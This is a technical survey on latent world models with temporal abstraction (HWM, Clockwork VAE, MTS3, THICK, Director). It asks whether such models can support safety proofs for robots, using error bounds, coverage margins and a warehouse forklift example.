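# Temporally Abstract Latent World Models as Targets for Safety Verification

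## Latent world models, timescales, and what a safety proof needs

A world model is a learned model that predicts how an agent's surroundings will change depending on what the agent does. Robots and game-playing programs use such models to compare courses of action before choosing one. Because cameras deliver far more detail than a decision needs, many systems first compress each observation into a vector of numbers and make all their predictions on the vector. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) defines a world model as a compressed model of the physical world's state transitions, built with finite computing resources.

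A robot that acts on a bad forecast can injure people, so researchers try to prove that a robot will avoid dangerous situations. Such a proof needs a mathematical model of the robot and its surroundings. For a robot that plans on compressed vectors, the obvious choice is the compressed model itself, and a version that predicts further ahead at each step looks even more tractable. Whether the proof helps protect people near the robot depends on how the compression represents dangerous situations.

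### Encoders, latents and rollouts

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), which introduced the robot planner HWM, describes a *latent world model* as an encoder and a predictor. The *encoder* E turns an observation o into a vector z = E(o), called the *latent* or latent state. The *predictor* F takes a latent and an action and forecasts the next latent. Many encoders take a history of observations and actions as input, because a single image doesn't show speeds or objects that have just gone behind a shelf.

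The latent is distinct from the physical state. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the safety literature, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat the latent as a summary of the past whose adequacy depends on the question being asked. They point out that two histories can be equivalent for predicting reward but differ in something that determines which action is safe.

To predict further ahead, the system repeatedly feeds the predicted latent back into the predictor with the next action, producing a *rollout*. HWM builds on planners that use model predictive control. Such a planner encodes an image of the goal, searches for the action sequence whose rollout ends nearest to the goal's latent, executes the first few actions, and replans from the new camera image.

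Errors in a rollout compound. Suppose that a single prediction is off by at most ε, and that F stretches the distance between two latents by a factor of at most L, its Lipschitz constant. If the rollout is already wrong by e after k steps, the next prediction starts from the wrong place. F stretches the old error to at most L·e and then adds a fresh ε. Starting from no error, the total after H steps is at most

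ε (1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε (L^H − 1)/(L − 1), for L ≠ 1.

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) proves a theorem of this kind for latent models. The bound on the error stays under a ceiling when L < 1, grows in proportion to H when L = 1, and grows geometrically when L > 1. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same geometric growth. Small changes in L can change the bound considerably. Over 16 steps, it is about 8ε for L = 0.9, 16ε for L = 1 and 36ε for L = 1.1.

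The theorem needs an ε that holds for every latent and every action, which is a much stronger requirement than a low average error on test data. Planners also tend to choose actions where the model's error is large, because a search for promising actions favours those whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, as Wang and colleagues note.

### Two kinds of temporal abstraction

*Temporal abstraction* means predicting or deciding over many primitive time steps at once. In a temporally abstract hierarchy, the *fine level* works one primitive step at a time, while each step of the *coarse level* covers many. The number of primitive steps in one coarse step is the *stride*. Researchers use "temporal abstraction" for two designs that a safety proof has to treat differently.

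HWM builds temporal abstraction into the world model itself. Its coarse predictor takes a *macro-action*, a single code for a sequence of primitive actions, and predicts the latent at the end of the sequence. The fine level then receives a predicted latent as its *subgoal*, an intermediate target to reach. The survey *World Models* (2026) gives the usual argument for such designs, which is that predicting over a longer horizon takes fewer recursive steps, so errors compound less. The HWM paper tested this on recorded robot data. To predict 2 seconds ahead, the fine model needed up to 16 steps and the coarse model needed one. The fine model was more accurate up to about 1 second, and the coarse model was more accurate from about 1.5 seconds. A single long prediction therefore has its own error, and it improves accuracy only once the fine model has accumulated more. The paper measured both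 errors as distances between latents, which do not convert directly into centimetres.

*Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that predicts where an agent will be if it follows a given policy for a random length of time, halting at each step with probability 1 − γ. With a γ of 0.99, a single prediction covers about a hundred steps on average. On long-horizon tasks, planning with these models brought a 200% relative improvement over planning single actions with a one-step model. The predictions give the share of discounted time that the agent spends in a region, but Farebrother and colleagues note that they lose statistics of whole trajectories. This loss matters for safety because an occupancy of 1% in a forbidden zone could mean that one run in a hundred spends all its time there, or that every run passes through it briefly.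 A rule against ever entering the zone would be broken by 1% of runs in the first case and by all of them in the second.

In the other design, the model still predicts one step at a time, and only the decisions cover longer periods. An upper policy picks a subgoal and keeps it for many steps while a lower policy pursues it, as in the agent Director. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, similarly distinguishes options from option models. An agent can have *options*, which are temporally extended behaviours, without having an *option model*, which predicts what will happen if the agent carries out such a behaviour.

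A verifier can inspect every step of a model like Director's, but the rollout is long and its errors compound. A model that predicts several timesteps ahead at once has a shorter rollout, but it produces no latent states between predictions for the verifier to inspect.

### What verification establishes

*Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes verification as checking a system against a specification written in mathematical logic. Exhaustive methods such as model checking and theorem proving cover all possible behaviours of the system. They scale badly to learned components, so statistical methods instead cover all but a small fraction δ of behaviours. Both approaches need a model of the system, a specification of what counts as safe, and a checker. The *verification target* is the model for which the checker proves that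 the specification holds.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) makes the best-known argument for putting a world model in that place. It argues that without a world model, a checker can only relate an AI system's inputs to its outputs, while harm depends on what those outputs cause. It also argues that testing alone cannot provide the assurance that society demands of aircraft or nuclear plants, because testers may miss a serious failure.

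A coarse model takes fewer steps to cover the same period, and its state can be smaller. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a more abstract state space can make specifications easier to express and verification more tractable, but that its predictions may be less accurate. Their toy calculation shows how much the number of steps can matter. If a model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a policy that is provably safe on the model is safe in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. With ε = 0.001 and ten minutes of operation, one step every 2 seconds gives 300 steps and a bound of 74%, while 16 steps every 2 seconds gives 4,800 steps and a bound below 1%. This comparison assumes that a coarse step is no more likely to be wrong than a fine one, which someone would have to show.

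A checker analyses the model, so it can prove something that is true of the model but false of the world. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a simulated robot whose latent world model had no training examples of entering the failure region. When the robot headed there, the model predicted that it would jump clear of the region and land somewhere safe. A safety analysis on that model would approve the manoeuvre. *When World Models Lie* (2026) considers *safety filters*, which check each proposed action and override dangerous ones, and reports that a filter built on an optimistic model becomes overconfident and steps in too late. The same paper observes that classical methods derive their guarantees from known dynamics and a well-specified failure set, neither of which comes with a learned latent space.

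So a further argument must show that a safety result proved for the model also holds for the physical system. One standard form of this argument uses a *sound abstraction*, a model in which every behaviour of the real system has a counterpart. If no behaviour of the model is unsafe, and the model's unsafe states include the counterparts of all the real unsafe states, then no real behaviour is unsafe. A neural network trained to predict well on average does not have this property by default. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a scale of world models from 0 to 5, on which a trained black-box simulator is at level 1 and formally verified abstractions of physical law are at level 4.

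### Four requirements and a forklift

Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, calls abstraction a contract between the learned model and the environment that the agent must maintain. In his example, a warehouse delivery robot that has trained mostly in the main corridor discovers a shortcut. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the training data did not include the forklifts that drive there.

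Suppose the robot and forklift in this example can approach each other at up to 3.5 m/s, the coarse model predicts one latent every 2 seconds, and the site rules require at least 1 metre of clearance at all times. A safety proof about this model can protect people only if the latent meets four requirements.

*Stability* is the requirement that the same latent value keep the same meaning across time, situations and retraining. (Control engineers use the word differently, for a system that settles back after a disturbance.) Suppose engineers locate the region of latent space where the encoder puts scenes with an approaching forklift, and write it into the specification as forbidden. If the encoder puts the same scenes somewhere else under night lighting, or after retraining on last month's data, the specification now forbids some harmless scene and the proof still succeeds. Training for prediction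 does little to prevent this, because one can permute the coordinates of every latent and adjust the predictor to match, leaving the prediction error unchanged. Macro-actions have the same weakness. The HWM paper notes that training determines their scale and range, so the planner has to take its search limits from the training data.

*Grounding* requires that the physically unsafe states correspond to a set of latents that someone can write down and check. In the warehouse, this fails if the encoder gives the same latent to an empty shortcut and to a shortcut with a forklift half hidden behind a rack. The set of physical states that share a latent is its *fiber*. As Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) explain in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, a filter that receives only the latent and the proposed action must treat both scenes the same way, so it either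 accepts the dangerous move or refuses the harmless one as well. A second encoder can recover information the first one dropped, but only if the camera recorded it.

Researchers commonly specify the unsafe set by learning it. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) trained a classifier on images labelled safe or unsafe and treated every latent with a negative score as a failure. This lets a robot arm avoid hazards that nobody has a formula for, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. But the learned specification has its own mistakes. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that even an exact solution would assure only that the robot tries to avoid failure "in its representation of the world".

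*Precision* means that the prediction error has a known bound smaller than the safety margin. If the model predicts a separation of 6 metres and its error is at most half a metre, the true separation is at least 5.5 metres. The prediction can't support a proof if the error is usually half a metre but has no known bound when a forklift appears in the shortcut.

*Coverage between steps* requires that the safety claim also hold at the moments a coarse model skips. Suppose a robot and a forklift must stay at least 1 metre apart, and their separation can change by at most 3.5 metres per second. If they are 3.5 metres apart at two checks 2 seconds apart, both checks pass, yet the two could have closed at full speed for one second, collided, and separated at full speed for the next. A near miss on crossing paths is more realistic and produces almost the same distances. Every moment between the checks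 is within one second of a check, so the separation can fall at most 3.5 metres below the level confirmed at both. To guarantee 1 metre throughout, the checked separation must therefore be at least 4.5 metres.

In general, if the required clearance is c, the separation changes at a rate of at most v, and the checks are a time Δ apart, both checked separations must be at least c + vΔ/2. The factor of one half applies only because there is a check at each end of the interval. No check follows the last checked instant of a plan, so the separation could fall by the full 7 metres over the next 2 seconds.

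The prediction error must be added to the coverage margin. If the coarse model is accurate to half a metre, it has to predict a separation of at least 5 metres at every check. A fine model with 16 steps in the same 2 seconds needs only 0.22 metres for coverage. If its compounded error also stays within half a metre, a predicted separation of 1.72 metres is enough. Lengthening the stride may reduce compounding, but it increases the coverage margin proportionally, and a robot that must keep 5 metres from every forklift will be stopped for much of the day.

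Another way to cover the gap is to label a whole stretch by its worst moment. Mootz and colleagues do this for actions that span several simulator steps, treating an action's outcome as a failure if a violation occurs at any time during the action. In the warehouse, a 2-second stretch would be labelled "unsafe" if the clearance fell below 1 metre at any point. This would make the 3.5-metre margin unnecessary, provided that somebody recorded the skipped moments when collecting the data and that the latent and the macro-action hold enough information to predict the label.

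### Four strengths of claim

Papers on latent safety use words like "safe" and "guarantee" for claims of very different strength. These claims differ in what they are about and what they assume.

A *sound proof about a surrogate model* establishes that the model standing in for the real system never violates the specification. One method is to compute the *reachable set*, which contains all states the model can be in after a given time from a given set of starting states, and show that it contains no unsafe states. Another is to find a *safety certificate*, a function whose checked properties imply that the system stays safe. The usual example is a barrier function, which is non-negative only on safe states. Under suitable control, the system never moves from a state where the function is non-negative to one where it is negative. For the warehouse, a proof might establish that none of the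 latents predicted at 2-second intervals over the next ten strides falls in the region marked "forklift too close".

A *proof that transfers to the real system* also has to connect the model to that system. The connection can be a sound abstraction, an extra margin at least as large as the damage that model error can do, or a bound on how far a policy's value in the model can differ from its value in the environment. All four requirements matter for this kind of proof, whereas a proof about the surrogate can succeed even when none of them is met.

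A *statistical bound* allows a small probability of failure and estimates it from data. *Conformal calibration* does this by setting a threshold from held-out cases. Suppose the warehouse has logged 199 hazards, each from a separate run, in which a move proposed by the planner led to a breach of clearance. A learned score rates how dangerous each move looked beforehand. To miss at most 5% of hazards, the engineers sort the 199 scores, take the tenth smallest as the threshold, and have the filter refuse every move that scores at or above it. A new hazard is equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks among the old ones, so the filter misses it with probability at most 10/200. This holds whatever the quality of the score. A poor score only makes the filter refuse more harmless moves, as Mootz and colleagues point out.

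The guarantee depends on the step about equally likely ranks, which holds only if the cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution satisfy this. The engineers must also fix the score before they look at the calibration cases. Successive frames from a single run are not independent draws, so a thousand frames of one near miss do not count as a thousand cases. And if the site opens a new loading bay, or a new planner proposes moves that the old one never did, new hazards no longer come from the distribution that produced the 199 calibration cases. Dalrymple and colleagues give a similar example from road traffic, where a failure rate measured over a million miles may stop holding once human drivers grow bolder around autonomous cars. They recommend assuming that such shifts will occur. Adaptive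 versions of conformal calibration, like the one in *When World Models Lie*, adjust to observed errors, but Mootz and colleagues describe the bound that adaptive methods give as one on a long-run average, which gives little assurance about a single case such as the next forklift.

Even with exchangeable data, the plain conformal bound holds only on average over the calibration sets one might have drawn. A bound of 5% needs at least 19 calibration cases, and a bound of 0.1% needs at least 999. With 19 cases, the formula in Lindemann and colleagues implies a roughly 14% chance of drawing a calibration set that yields a filter missing more than 10% of hazards. A *PAC guarantee* (for "probably approximately correct") instead ensures that the failure rate is at most δ with probability at least 1 − β over the calibration data. This requires more data: over 900 cases for δ = 5% and β = 1%, under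 the simplest correction Lindemann and colleagues give.

A *measured success rate* summarizes the results of a set of trials. HWM placed a cup correctly in 70% of 50 trials on a real robot arm, while the same fine-level model without a hierarchy never succeeded. Nakamura and colleagues report that their filter cut safety failures by 63.6% compared with an unfiltered policy. Such results can provide statistical bounds if the trials are independent and resemble later use. For example, 300 runs without a collision support a collision rate below 1% with 95% confidence. HWM's 70% measures only whether the cup was placed correctly, not what the arm passed close to on the way.

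## Recurrent models whose levels update at different rates

One way to make a latent world model work over long strides is to split its state into parts and update some of them less often. Between 2021 and 2024, several groups built models of video and robot motion this way to get longer forecasts, though none attempted a safety proof. Newer planners such as HWM and the jumpy models of Farebrother and colleagues, both from 2026, instead train a predictor to cover the long stride directly. The older models are still useful for thinking about verification because every coarse model needs a rule for when a coarse step ends, and they differ on that rule. Some use a clock and others use the data.

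### A fixed clock for each level

*Clockwork Variational Autoencoders* (Saxena, Ba and Hafner, 2021) presents a video predictor built from a stack of recurrent latents. The bottom latent updates at every frame, and each level above updates k times less often than the one below. Between updates, a level copies its previous value. With three levels and k = 6, the usual setting in the experiments, the levels update every 1, 6 and 36 frames.

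During generation, the top level computes its next latent from its own previous latent. Each lower level uses its own previous latent and the current latent of the level above, so one second-level latent influences six bottom-level latents in a row. A decoder then turns each bottom-level latent into an image. Since generation passes no information upwards, a verifier could roll out the top level alone, at one step per 36 frames.

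When the model processes real video, an encoder also gives each level the frames in that level's current window. The top latent therefore summarizes 36 frames, and the model can't finish computing it until the last frame arrives. A safety monitor that needed this latent at the start of the window would have to use a forecast of it.

Training rewards accurate images and penalises each update by a KL divergence, which measures how far the latent moves from what the model would have predicted without the new frames. This divergence puts an upper limit on how much information a level takes from the video. Slow levels incur fewer penalties because they update less often, so training tends to put lasting facts, such as the colour of a wall, in the slower levels near the top.

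Saxena and colleagues tested the model on videos of Minecraft journeys, people walking and boxing, mazes, and handwritten digits bouncing around a frame. Across four measures of image quality, it ranked 2.25 on average among five models, where 1 is best. The same hierarchy with every level updating at every frame came second at 2.62, so slower updates gave a modest advantage on these scores. The advantage was clearer over long horizons. In Minecraft, the forecasts stayed accurate for over 400 frames, while earlier models failed by about frame 150.

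On the bouncing digits, the Clockwork model kept the digits' identities correct for all 1,000 frames, but its predicted positions were accurate only until about frame 100 and merely plausible after that. A warehouse forecast with the same pattern of errors would still include a forklift long after the forklift's predicted position had become wrong. The model also takes no actions as input, so it can't predict how the outcome would differ if a robot braked instead of driving on.

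Two experiments examined what each level stores. In the first, Saxena and colleagues withheld the opening frames of a maze video from only the top level. The forecasts had the correct camera position and nearby walls but the wrong textures, so the top level had been storing the textures. A clearance rule concerns positions, which the faster levels stored in this maze. In the second experiment, on the digits, the penalties of a three-level model were 367 nats at the bottom, 45 in the middle and 6 at the top (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Identifying two digits takes about 5 nats.

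The second experiment varied the speed of the digits in the training videos. The bottom level took in more information and the upper levels less when the digits moved faster, while the middle and top levels took in more when they moved slower. Saxena and colleagues present this as a useful adaptation, but it is a problem for stability. For example, the middle level might encode the positions of forklifts that move at walking pace in the training data. If engineers retrain the model on a site with faster forklifts, that information may move to the bottom level. A forbidden region defined in the middle level would then no longer refer to forklifts, even though every level still updates on the same schedule.

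Slow levels are also trained on few transitions. The training videos were 100 frames long, so with three levels and k = 8 the top level takes only one step within each video. Saxena and colleagues list this as a limitation. A proof that rolled the top level forward ten times would chain transitions that the model had only learned one at a time.

### Uncertainty from a formula

The Clockwork model makes random forecasts, so estimating its uncertainty requires many rollouts. Shaj, Gholam Zadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Multi Time Scale World Models*, designed a two-rate model, MTS3, that calculates its uncertainty directly. It takes actions as input and forecasts positions and joint angles instead of images. A slow latent l stays constant for a window of H steps and shifts the behaviour of the fast latent z within that window:

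z_t = A z_(t−1) + B a_(t−1) + C l + noise with covariance Q.

The model treats l as Gaussian with mean μ and covariance Σ. Because l enters linearly, the model can average over its possible values exactly. Given the previous z and action, the next z is Gaussian with mean A z_(t−1) + B a_(t−1) + Cμ and covariance Q + CΣCᵀ. The term CΣCᵀ is the uncertainty that comes from the slow level. The slow latent follows a similar linear equation, driven by a summary of all the actions in the window. *Learning World Models With Hierarchical Temporal Abstractions* (2024) defines the same kind of model for any number of timescales.

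This formula is exact for one step, but the model's update equations apply it repeatedly, adding CΣCᵀ at every step as if the error in l were independent each time. The same l acts throughout the window, so its error pushes z in the same direction at every step. If z and l are scalars and A = C = 1, the repeated formula gives a variance of HΣ from this error after H steps, while the correct value is H²Σ. For H = 30, the calculated standard deviation is too small by a factor of about 5.5. Training could compensate by inflating the noise terms, but the method doesn't guarantee this.

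Shaj and colleagues tested MTS3 on six datasets, including recordings from a real excavator. It forecast the next 12 seconds, or 1,200 time steps, from 1.5 seconds of excavator data. They scored uncertainty by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model assigns more probability density to what happened. MTS3 had the best score on five datasets and lost to a transformer on the sixth, a maze task. These scores rank the models against each other but don't establish *calibration*, which would mean, for example, that outcomes fall inside the model's 95% intervals 95% of the time.

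Calibrated uncertainty would help a verifier set a margin. Suppose a warehouse robot's forecasts of its separation from a forklift have Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of half a metre, and the robot checks the separation every 2 seconds for ten minutes. For the robot to have less than a 1% chance of overestimating the separation by more than the margin at any of the 300 checks, the chance at each check can be at most 1 in 30,000. That takes a margin of about four standard deviations, or 2 metres. With 1 metre of required clearance and 3.5 metres to cover the time between checks, the robot would need a predicted separation of 6.5 metres.

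This would be a statistical bound that depends on the errors being Gaussian far out in the tail. Checking that 95% intervals are right gives little evidence about errors that should occur once in 30,000 cases. A variance alone also cannot give a worst-case limit, because a Gaussian distribution assigns some probability to errors of any size.

Intervals can also be calibrated on average but too wide in empty corridors and too narrow near forklifts. This is a particular risk for MTS3, because its learned noise terms do not depend on the latent state, and its decoder calculates a forecast's variance from the latent covariance alone. Two forecasts that start with the same covariance and use the same actions therefore get the same uncertainty, even if one robot is in an open corridor and the other is at a blind corner.

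The fixed update schedule makes some errors easier to find. With windows of 30 or 75 steps, Shaj and colleagues saw the excavator forecasts jump each time the slow latent updated. A real excavator arm moves continuously, so if its forecast position jumps by 20 centimetres in one time step, when the arm can move at most 2, at least one of the forecasts before and after the jump is wrong by at least 9 centimetres. An engineer who knows the schedule can check for jumps at those steps, though a smooth forecast can also be wrong.

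### Levels that learn when to update

*Long-Horizon Video Prediction Using a Dynamic Latent Hierarchy* (Zakharov, Guo and Fountas, 2022) describes a model that updates each level above the bottom one only when it detects a change, whereas a fixed clock updates a level whether or not anything has changed. At each frame, the model compares a newly inferred latent with two predictions, one in which the latent has stayed the same and one in which it has changed. It updates the level if the second prediction fits better. A level can change only if the level below it has changed, and the bottom level updates at every frame.

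This model scored higher than the Clockwork model on all three datasets in Zakharov and colleagues' comparison. On the bouncing digits, it scored 0.78 against 0.68 on a measure of image similarity where higher is better. Some of the gap may come from the scoring procedure. Zakharov and colleagues say they report the best of 100 sampled forecasts, but their Clockwork scores for digits and mazes are identical to the averages Saxena and colleagues had published.

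A test with random events gives a better reason to let the data set the timing. Zakharov and colleagues made a video of a moving ball that changed colour at each frame with probability 0.1. Their model produced clean colour changes, while the Clockwork model struggled to. They explain that a single Gaussian has to cover both the old and the new colour, so it also assigns probability to latents in between that represent nothing real. MTS3 also forecasts with single Gaussians, so its forecast for a forklift that might turn left or right could centre on a path the forklift will never take.

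Gumbsch, Sajid and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Hierarchical World Models with Adaptive Temporal Abstractions from Discrete Latent Dynamics*, applied learned timing to agents that act. They trace the idea back to 1992, when Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a stack of recurrent networks in which an upper network stays inactive until the one below mispredicts its next input. Their own system is called THICK. Its low-level latent has three parts:

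- z, a random code that depends on the current image
- h, a memory of 256 numbers that updates at every step
- c, a *context* of 16 numbers that updates rarely

A gate Λ controls the context. At each step the network proposes a new context ĉ and computes

c_t = Λ_t ĉ_t + (1 − Λ_t) c_(t−1),

with a separate gate value between 0 and 1 for each of the 16 numbers. When the gate is 0, the context stays exactly the same. Training penalizes each opening of the gate by the same amount, however small the change. The network could avoid this penalty by never using the context, so Gumbsch and colleagues also train it to make coarse predictions without access to h. To make these predictions well, it has to store useful information in c.

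The result is a series of stretches with constant context. From any point in a stretch, a high-level network learns to predict the code z and the action just before the next context change, the time until that change, and the reward collected on the way, skipping the steps in between. The low-level model then uses the predicted code and action to compute the new context. In a dungeon game, for example, the high level only has to predict that the agent will stand at a closed door and open it, which is easier than predicting an unseen room. Several changes may be possible from the same point, so the high level also learns a small set of codes, three or five in the experiments, that select among them.

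Gumbsch and colleagues used these predictions in two ways. THICK PlaNet searches over sequences of high-level codes and takes the predicted state before the first context change as its subgoal. A low-level planner then looks 12 steps ahead for actions that earn reward and approach the subgoal. The system usually keeps the subgoal until the context changes. THICK Dreamer trains a single policy without subgoals, and the high-level predictions make up 10% of its estimate of the future reward from a state.

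In MiniHack, a set of dungeon puzzles, THICK Dreamer matched or outperformed its non-hierarchical counterpart DreamerV2 on every task. In another game, where the agent must step on five pads in a fixed order, THICK Dreamer started with a million steps of exploration data and needed 340,000 more to reach 95% of the best reward, while DreamerV2 needed 590,000 more. With a simulated robot arm, THICK PlaNet showed no clear benefit on a short task with frequent rewards, but it did better at opening a door and picking up a ball. These experiments measured rewards or task success, not safety.

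The context tends to change at events that people would recognize, such as when the agent picks up a key or opens a door, or when the robot grasps a handle. Gumbsch and colleagues selected crucial moments in four MiniHack tasks, such as the moment before picking up an item, and checked whether the context changed within one step of them. It did in 89% to 97% of cases, averaged over seven separately trained models. Context changes spread at random would have to occur at more than half of all steps to reach 90%. But the test covers only moments the researchers chose as important, so it does not show how many of the other context changes had a recognizable cause.

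### What a proof can build on

With a fixed clock, a verifier knows the longest gap between coarse predictions before seeing any data. In the warehouse example, a 2-second gap requires a checked separation of 4.5 metres, including the required 1 metre of clearance. H-JEPA, a proposed stack of latent predictors, also uses fixed strides, so the same calculation would apply. If a learned context lasted 6 seconds, the separation would have to be 11.5 metres. THICK sets no maximum duration, so no finite distance is enough for every context. It predicts the time until the next change, but without an error bound.

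Engineers could impose a maximum segment length, as in VTA, an earlier video model that Gumbsch and colleagues describe. They consider the limit a disadvantage because it requires prior knowledge of the data, but the coverage argument requires a strictly enforced limit. Engineers could also check the fine level, which still updates at every step in all of these models, but this requires a long rollout.

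THICK's training does not encourage the context to change whenever a hazard appears, which would make learned boundaries more useful than a clock. Gumbsch and colleagues note that when a situation is fully visible and highly predictable, the gate stays shut almost regardless of the penalty's size. The context is useful mainly for remembering what the current image doesn't show. A forklift approaching at a steady speed in plain view may therefore cause no context change, and the high-level model could skip over a near miss.

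The evidence on whether boundaries recur after retraining is mixed. The 89% to 97% figures come from seven random seeds, so separately trained models tend to change context at the same important moments when the task and settings stay the same. Agreement was weakest in the most complicated dungeon, where the standard deviation was 16 percentage points. Zakharov and colleagues found that versions of their video model with two to five levels all used an average of 1.2 to 1.4 levels per frame. This is weaker evidence, because two models can update equally often but at different moments.

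Changing the settings can change the boundaries completely. In the robot's door task, a weak penalty on gate openings led the context to change at every step. In a game with four pads, Gumbsch and colleagues report that under one of the stronger penalties, the context stopped changing at some point after the agent had learned the task, without hurting its performance. Engineers who monitored only the reward would not have noticed, but a proof that relied on context changes would no longer have applied. The gate also includes random noise, so processing the same recording twice can produce different boundaries.

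Retraining may change the context values even if the context boundaries stay the same. Two networks could both change context when the agent picks up a key, yet represent "has the key" with unrelated vectors. Gumbsch and colleagues did not compare the vectors learned from different seeds. An engineer who had marked certain contexts as unsafe would have to identify them again after each retraining. The Clockwork model needs the same relabelling, because only its update schedule is certain to stay the same.

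A model checker can examine every state of a finite system, but THICK's contexts do not form a small, fixed set that it could check this way. They change at discrete times, but each one consists of 16 real numbers, and the gate can blend the old context with the proposed one in any proportion. The code z has a finite number of values, but its 32 variables have 32 options each, which gives about 10^48 combinations.

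Gumbsch and colleagues say that the context alone is too coarse to predict the current z, and that their high-level network needs both the context and z. If one built a finite model by grouping similar contexts into a manageable number of states, and an empty corridor shared a context with an occupied one, the model would be either overcautious or unsound, as with the half-hidden forklift in the shortcut.

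## Director's manager and its learned latent goals

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) introduces Director, an agent designed to learn long tasks from camera images when rewards are rare. Its upper level, the *manager*, picks a goal every eight time steps, and its lower level, the *worker*, picks an action at every step. Director looks more promising for a model checker than THICK because the manager chooses its goals from a finite list of codes. But these goals are the manager's actions. The states are still continuous vectors of 1,024 numbers, and the world model predicts them one step at a time.

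### How Director picks and pursues a goal

Director's encoder combines the previous latent, the last action and the new camera image into the current latent s. Its predictor forecasts the next latent without using the corresponding image. Training favours latents that are easy to predict and contain enough information to reconstruct the image and the reward.

Choosing 1,024 real numbers as a goal would be hard for the manager, so a *goal autoencoder* learns to compress each latent into a short code z and to expand the code back into a latent. A code consists of eight choices with eight options each, which gives 8^8, or about 16.8 million, possible codes. The autoencoder minimizes

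‖dec(z) − s‖² + KL( enc(z | s) ‖ uniform ).

The first term keeps the expanded code close to the original latent, and the second encourages the encoder to use all the codes.

Every eighth step, the manager takes the current latent as input and selects a code z, which the decoder expands into a goal g = dec(z). The manager learns to maximize the task reward plus an exploration bonus weighted one tenth as much. This bonus is the autoencoder's reconstruction error on the latents the agent reaches, which tends to be large in unfamiliar places.

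The worker receives the current latent and the goal. In the standard version it gets no task reward, only a reward for matching the goal:

r = (g · s) / m², where m is the larger of ‖g‖ and ‖s‖ and s is the latent after the action.

The reward reaches 1 only when the latent equals the goal. For a reward of r, the distance between the two vectors can be as large as m√(2(1 − r)), where m is the length of the longer vector. At r = 0.99, the distance can still be 14% of m. Whether the mismatch concerns the colour of a wall or the position of a forklift cannot be determined from the reward alone.

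Both policies learn from imagined rollouts of 16 steps, enough for two goals. Director's maze experiments run at 50 steps per second, so the agent imagines states only 0.32 seconds ahead. Learned value functions called critics estimate the rewards that come later, but they don't predict states, so a verifier can't use them to determine where the robot will be in 2 seconds.

### Results on tasks with rare rewards

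In the Ant Maze tests, a simulated four-legged robot has to find a target using its joint sensors and a first-person camera. An episode lasts 3,000 steps, or one minute, and the robot scores one point for every step it touches the target. Director learned to reach the target reliably in all four mazes. DreamerV2, which has no hierarchy, succeeded only in the smallest. Plan2Explore, a non-hierarchical agent with an exploration bonus, often flipped the robot over and solved none of the mazes.

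Hafner and colleagues plotted these results as learning curves. Sharma, Hoffmann and Namboodiri (2025) reran Director and reported exact scores in *Multi-Resolution Skills for HRL Agents*. Director averaged 2,035 points in a medium maze and 1,982 in a large one, so the robot spent about two-thirds of each episode at the target. DreamerV3, a newer agent without a hierarchy, scored 0 in both, although it trained four times as often. The scoring does not penalize hitting walls on the way to the target.

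In a second set of tests, called Pin Pad, the agent moves a square over coloured pads and earns 10 points for stepping on all of them in the right order. Director found the order with three, four, five and six pads. Plan2Explore struggled with five pads and failed with six.

Director's hierarchy was less useful for fast movements with frequent rewards. On a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, Sharma and colleagues measured 435 points for Director and 922 for DreamerV3. Hafner and colleagues had found that Director could match DreamerV2 on standard tasks if the worker also received the task reward.

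They also changed parts of Director to see which ones it needed:

- Without the goal autoencoder, the manager had to output all 1,024 numbers itself. This worked surprisingly well in some environments but failed in those with rarer rewards.
- In the Ant Maze, the manager needed its exploration bonus to learn. Giving the worker a bonus as well made its leg movements too chaotic.
- Rewarding the worker for a small Euclidean distance to the goal worked much worse than rewards based on the product g · s. Hafner and colleagues suspect that the product lets a goal ignore parts of the state by setting them to zero.

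If the last point is correct, some goals are not complete states, and an engineer can't assume that a zero in a goal vector describes the world.

### Coarse decisions on a one-step model

*IQL-TD-MPC* (2023), which describes a later hierarchical agent, points out that Director's world model is not temporally abstract, so a verifier has no coarse model to check. Hafner and colleagues list temporally abstract dynamics as future work.

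One can still define such a model by running the worker and the world model together for eight steps. Given a latent and a code, the worker picks an action at each step and the world model predicts the next latent. *SCOPE* (2025) builds a coarse model this way for an agent in text environments. It rolls out the lower policy on the fine world model to check whether the agent can reach a proposed subgoal within a set number of steps. This check covers one starting state at a time, but a proof would have to cover all of them.

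The worker also becomes part of the coarse model. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* (2021) explains that the distribution of outcomes for a given subgoal changes whenever the lower policy changes. Hafner and colleagues saw a consequence of this in one maze, where the manager used more intermediate goals early in training and fewer once the worker had learned to reach distant ones. A proof about the early worker would not apply to the later one, even with the same world model.

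A step-by-step model makes coverage between steps easy. If the warehouse robot ran at 50 steps per second, a closing speed of 3.5 m/s would require a coverage margin of only 3.5 centimetres. Precision is harder, because a 2-second forecast takes 100 predictions. The earlier bound on total error is 170ε for L = 1.01, but about 138,000ε for L = 1.1. *Exploring the limits of Hierarchical World Models in Reinforcement Learning* (Schiewer, Subramoney and Wiskott, 2024) puts the longest reasonable rollout for this type of model at around 15 to 20 steps.

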